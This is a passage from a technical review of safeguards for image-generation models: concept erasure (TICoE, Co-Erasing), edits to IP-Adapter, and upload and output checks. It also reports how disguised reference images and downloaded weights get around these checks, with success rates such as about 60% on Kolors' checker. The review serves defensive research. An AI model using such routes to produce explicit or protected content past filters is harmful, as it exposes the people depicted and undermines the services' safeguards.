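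TICoE adds noise to the latent of a generated picture and resizes it to full, three-quarter and half size. A small transformer combines the three versions and adds the result back to the latent. Large outlines and small details can then both inform the erasure. The denoiser *θ*\* trains on the combined latent *z<sub>f</sub>* with the loss

$$\left\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_f, e_c) - \big(\epsilon_\theta(z_f, \varnothing) - \gamma\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_f, e_c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_f, \varnothing)]\big) \right\rVert^2$$

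where *θ* is the frozen original and γ sets the strength. This is again ESD's target. The picture changes which latent the denoiser works on, but the condition it learns to oppose is still the text mixture *e<sub>c</sub>*. The loss never asks the model to suppress a concept in the latent under an empty prompt, which is how someone might use IP-Adapter.

After erasing "gun", TICoE allowed two attacks that optimise prompts to recover the concept in 2% and 4% of cases, compared with 10% and 15% for Co-Erasing. TICoE also did much less damage to similar objects. With guns erased, the model drew a requested camera 92.1% of the time under TICoE and 39.7% under Co-Erasing, compared with 92.5% for the unedited model. Image guidance can evidently erase things that merely look like the target. TICoE took 52 minutes to train and Co-Erasing took 121. TICoE's developers produced the figures for both methods,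 and their three measures of erasure all use text prompts, without an adapter or structural control.

### Editing the add-on itself

If the concept enters through the adapter, a developer could edit the adapter. The simplest edit finds a direction *u* in the space of image tokens that represents the concept and removes it before the tokens reach the attention layers. With *u* scaled to length 1, a token *c* becomes

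$$c' = c - (c\cdot u)\,u$$

Multiplying the adapter's projections by the same filter gives an identical result. The edited *K′* and *V′* would then lack any information the direction carried, under any prompt and at any scale.

Removing *u* also weakens harmless references that share part of that direction. A token whose cosine similarity with *u* is 0.3 loses 9% of its squared length, and one at 0.6 loses 36%. Removing nudity could therefore affect a picture of a swimmer, and removing Van Gogh could affect references by other painters who used thick strokes. A single direction may also miss part of the concept, especially in the grid version, which spreads a picture over 16 tokens.

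Retraining the adapter to oppose pictures of the concept would be more flexible, but a variant of Co-Erasing suggests it could reduce image quality. When Li, Xu and colleagues erased nudity using pictures alone, without the text condition or the filter, the Fréchet distance rose to 25.82, compared with 17.29 for text alone. For Van Gogh it reached 28.75. They edited the denoiser, so editing the adapter might have a different effect, but a developer would need to check how well the retrained adapter follows ordinary references.

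For structural controls, editing ControlNet's copy of the encoder removes its response to the word but leaves the shape in the map.

### Checking what goes in

A service can also refuse forbidden reference images before generating anything. An ordinary nudity detector can catch an openly explicit upload, but not a harmless-looking painting that has been altered to move its features towards explicit content. The check therefore has to use the adapter's own image encoder, where that shift is detectable.

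Chen and colleagues measured how similar each reference image's features were to the word "nudity". With the encoder for the global adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.5, harmless paintings averaged 0.169 (standard deviation 0.028) and disguised ones 0.296 (0.011). They conclude that a service could set a threshold between the two groups, but don't report how many images it would misclassify.

If both groups follow a bell curve, a threshold set the same number of standard deviations from each average would misclassify roughly less than 0.1% of each group for this adapter. For the other four combinations of model and adapter, the estimate is between 1.4% and 2.6%. At 2%, a service would refuse 200 of every 10,000 harmless uploads. The threshold also has to change with the encoder, since harmless paintings averaged 0.340 on SDXL's global adapter.

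These figures are probably optimistic for a public service. The sample of paintings was small, and someone who knew about the check could try to design a disguise to get past it. A nudity check would also block a museum's photograph of a classical nude, even if the user wanted only its colours. Existing services already seem to refuse some safe images, as Gemini did in the tests by Yang, Wu and colleagues.

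Another option is to purify uploaded images before the encoder reads them. Chen and colleagues tested Diffpure, which does this with a diffusion model. It seemed about as good as FARE at first, but did clearly worse once their attack accounted for its randomness. They didn't evaluate JPEG compression, arguing that it gives a false sense of security in this setting.

Styles and faces are harder to screen. A service could compare uploaded faces with a register of protected people, but most private people wouldn't be on it. A style check would have to recognise an artist's work without rejecting the work of everyone they influenced. A service that extracts control maps itself can inspect the original photographs, but a user who uploads a finished skeleton or depth map gives it almost nothing to inspect.

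### Checking what comes out

Output checks work the same way whether a concept entered through a text prompt, a reference image or a control map, but they are limited by the accuracy of their detectors. In Chen and colleagues' tests with the SDXL grid adapter, NudeNet missed 8.8% of explicit images and the Stable Diffusion safety checker missed 3.2%. If their misses were independent, a service that blocked anything flagged by either would miss about 0.3%. It would also wrongly block up to 6.4% of harmless images.

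The true miss rate could be much higher. Both detectors may fail on the same blurred or crowded pictures, and NudeNet missed far more in Liu and colleagues' audit. Chen and colleagues got explicit images past the checker on Kolors' website about 60% of the time with one specially designed reference. That checker also rarely caught small exposed body parts.

At full adapter scale without any defence, the safety checker flagged between 3.6% and 7.0% of images made from harmless, untouched paintings, depending on the model. Each flagged image would become a refusal after the service had already generated it.

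### Hosted services and downloaded weights

A hosted service can combine all these measures, while someone who downloads the weights decides which of them to keep.

| Defence | Hosted service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | Runs on every request | User can leave it out |
| FARE encoder | Service loads it | User can load the original encoder |
| Edited adapter or ControlNet | Service offers only that version | User can attach the ordinary public version |
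| Cap on the adapter scale | Service sets it | User sets the scale |
| Upload and output checks | Run on every request | User can remove them |
| Erasure in the denoiser's weights | Active | Active until the user retrains or replaces the weights |

A service can also keep its image encoder private, which makes disguised references harder to create. Chen and colleagues tested disguises made for one encoder on models that used another. With the first version, at most 3.9% of outputs contained nudity and 29.3% were unsafe. An improved version raised those figures to 36.4% and 73.6%, although both tests allowed pixel changes twice as large as in the main experiments. Secrecy therefore slows attackers but isn't reliable protection, and it does nothing against users who upload openly explicit pictures.

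For downloaded weights, only the defences in the last row of the table still apply. Chen and colleagues tested two weight edits, ESD-u and SafeGen, with IP-Adapter, and these edits gave little or disputed protection. Users may not need to defeat the erasure at all. Chen and colleagues point out that many open generators and plug-ins are available, and that the open releases of Kolors and SDXL come without a safety checker.

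Erasing a concept from the weights matters more when the developer never releases the unerased model. Users then can't go back to the original and may have to wait for someone to build an adapter for the new model. Training that adapter could bring the concept back. IP-Adapter learns by reconstructing captioned pictures, so if the training set contains the erased concept, the adapter is trained to make the denoiser draw it. The developer can filter the training set for an official adapter, but other people can train their own on any pictures they choose.
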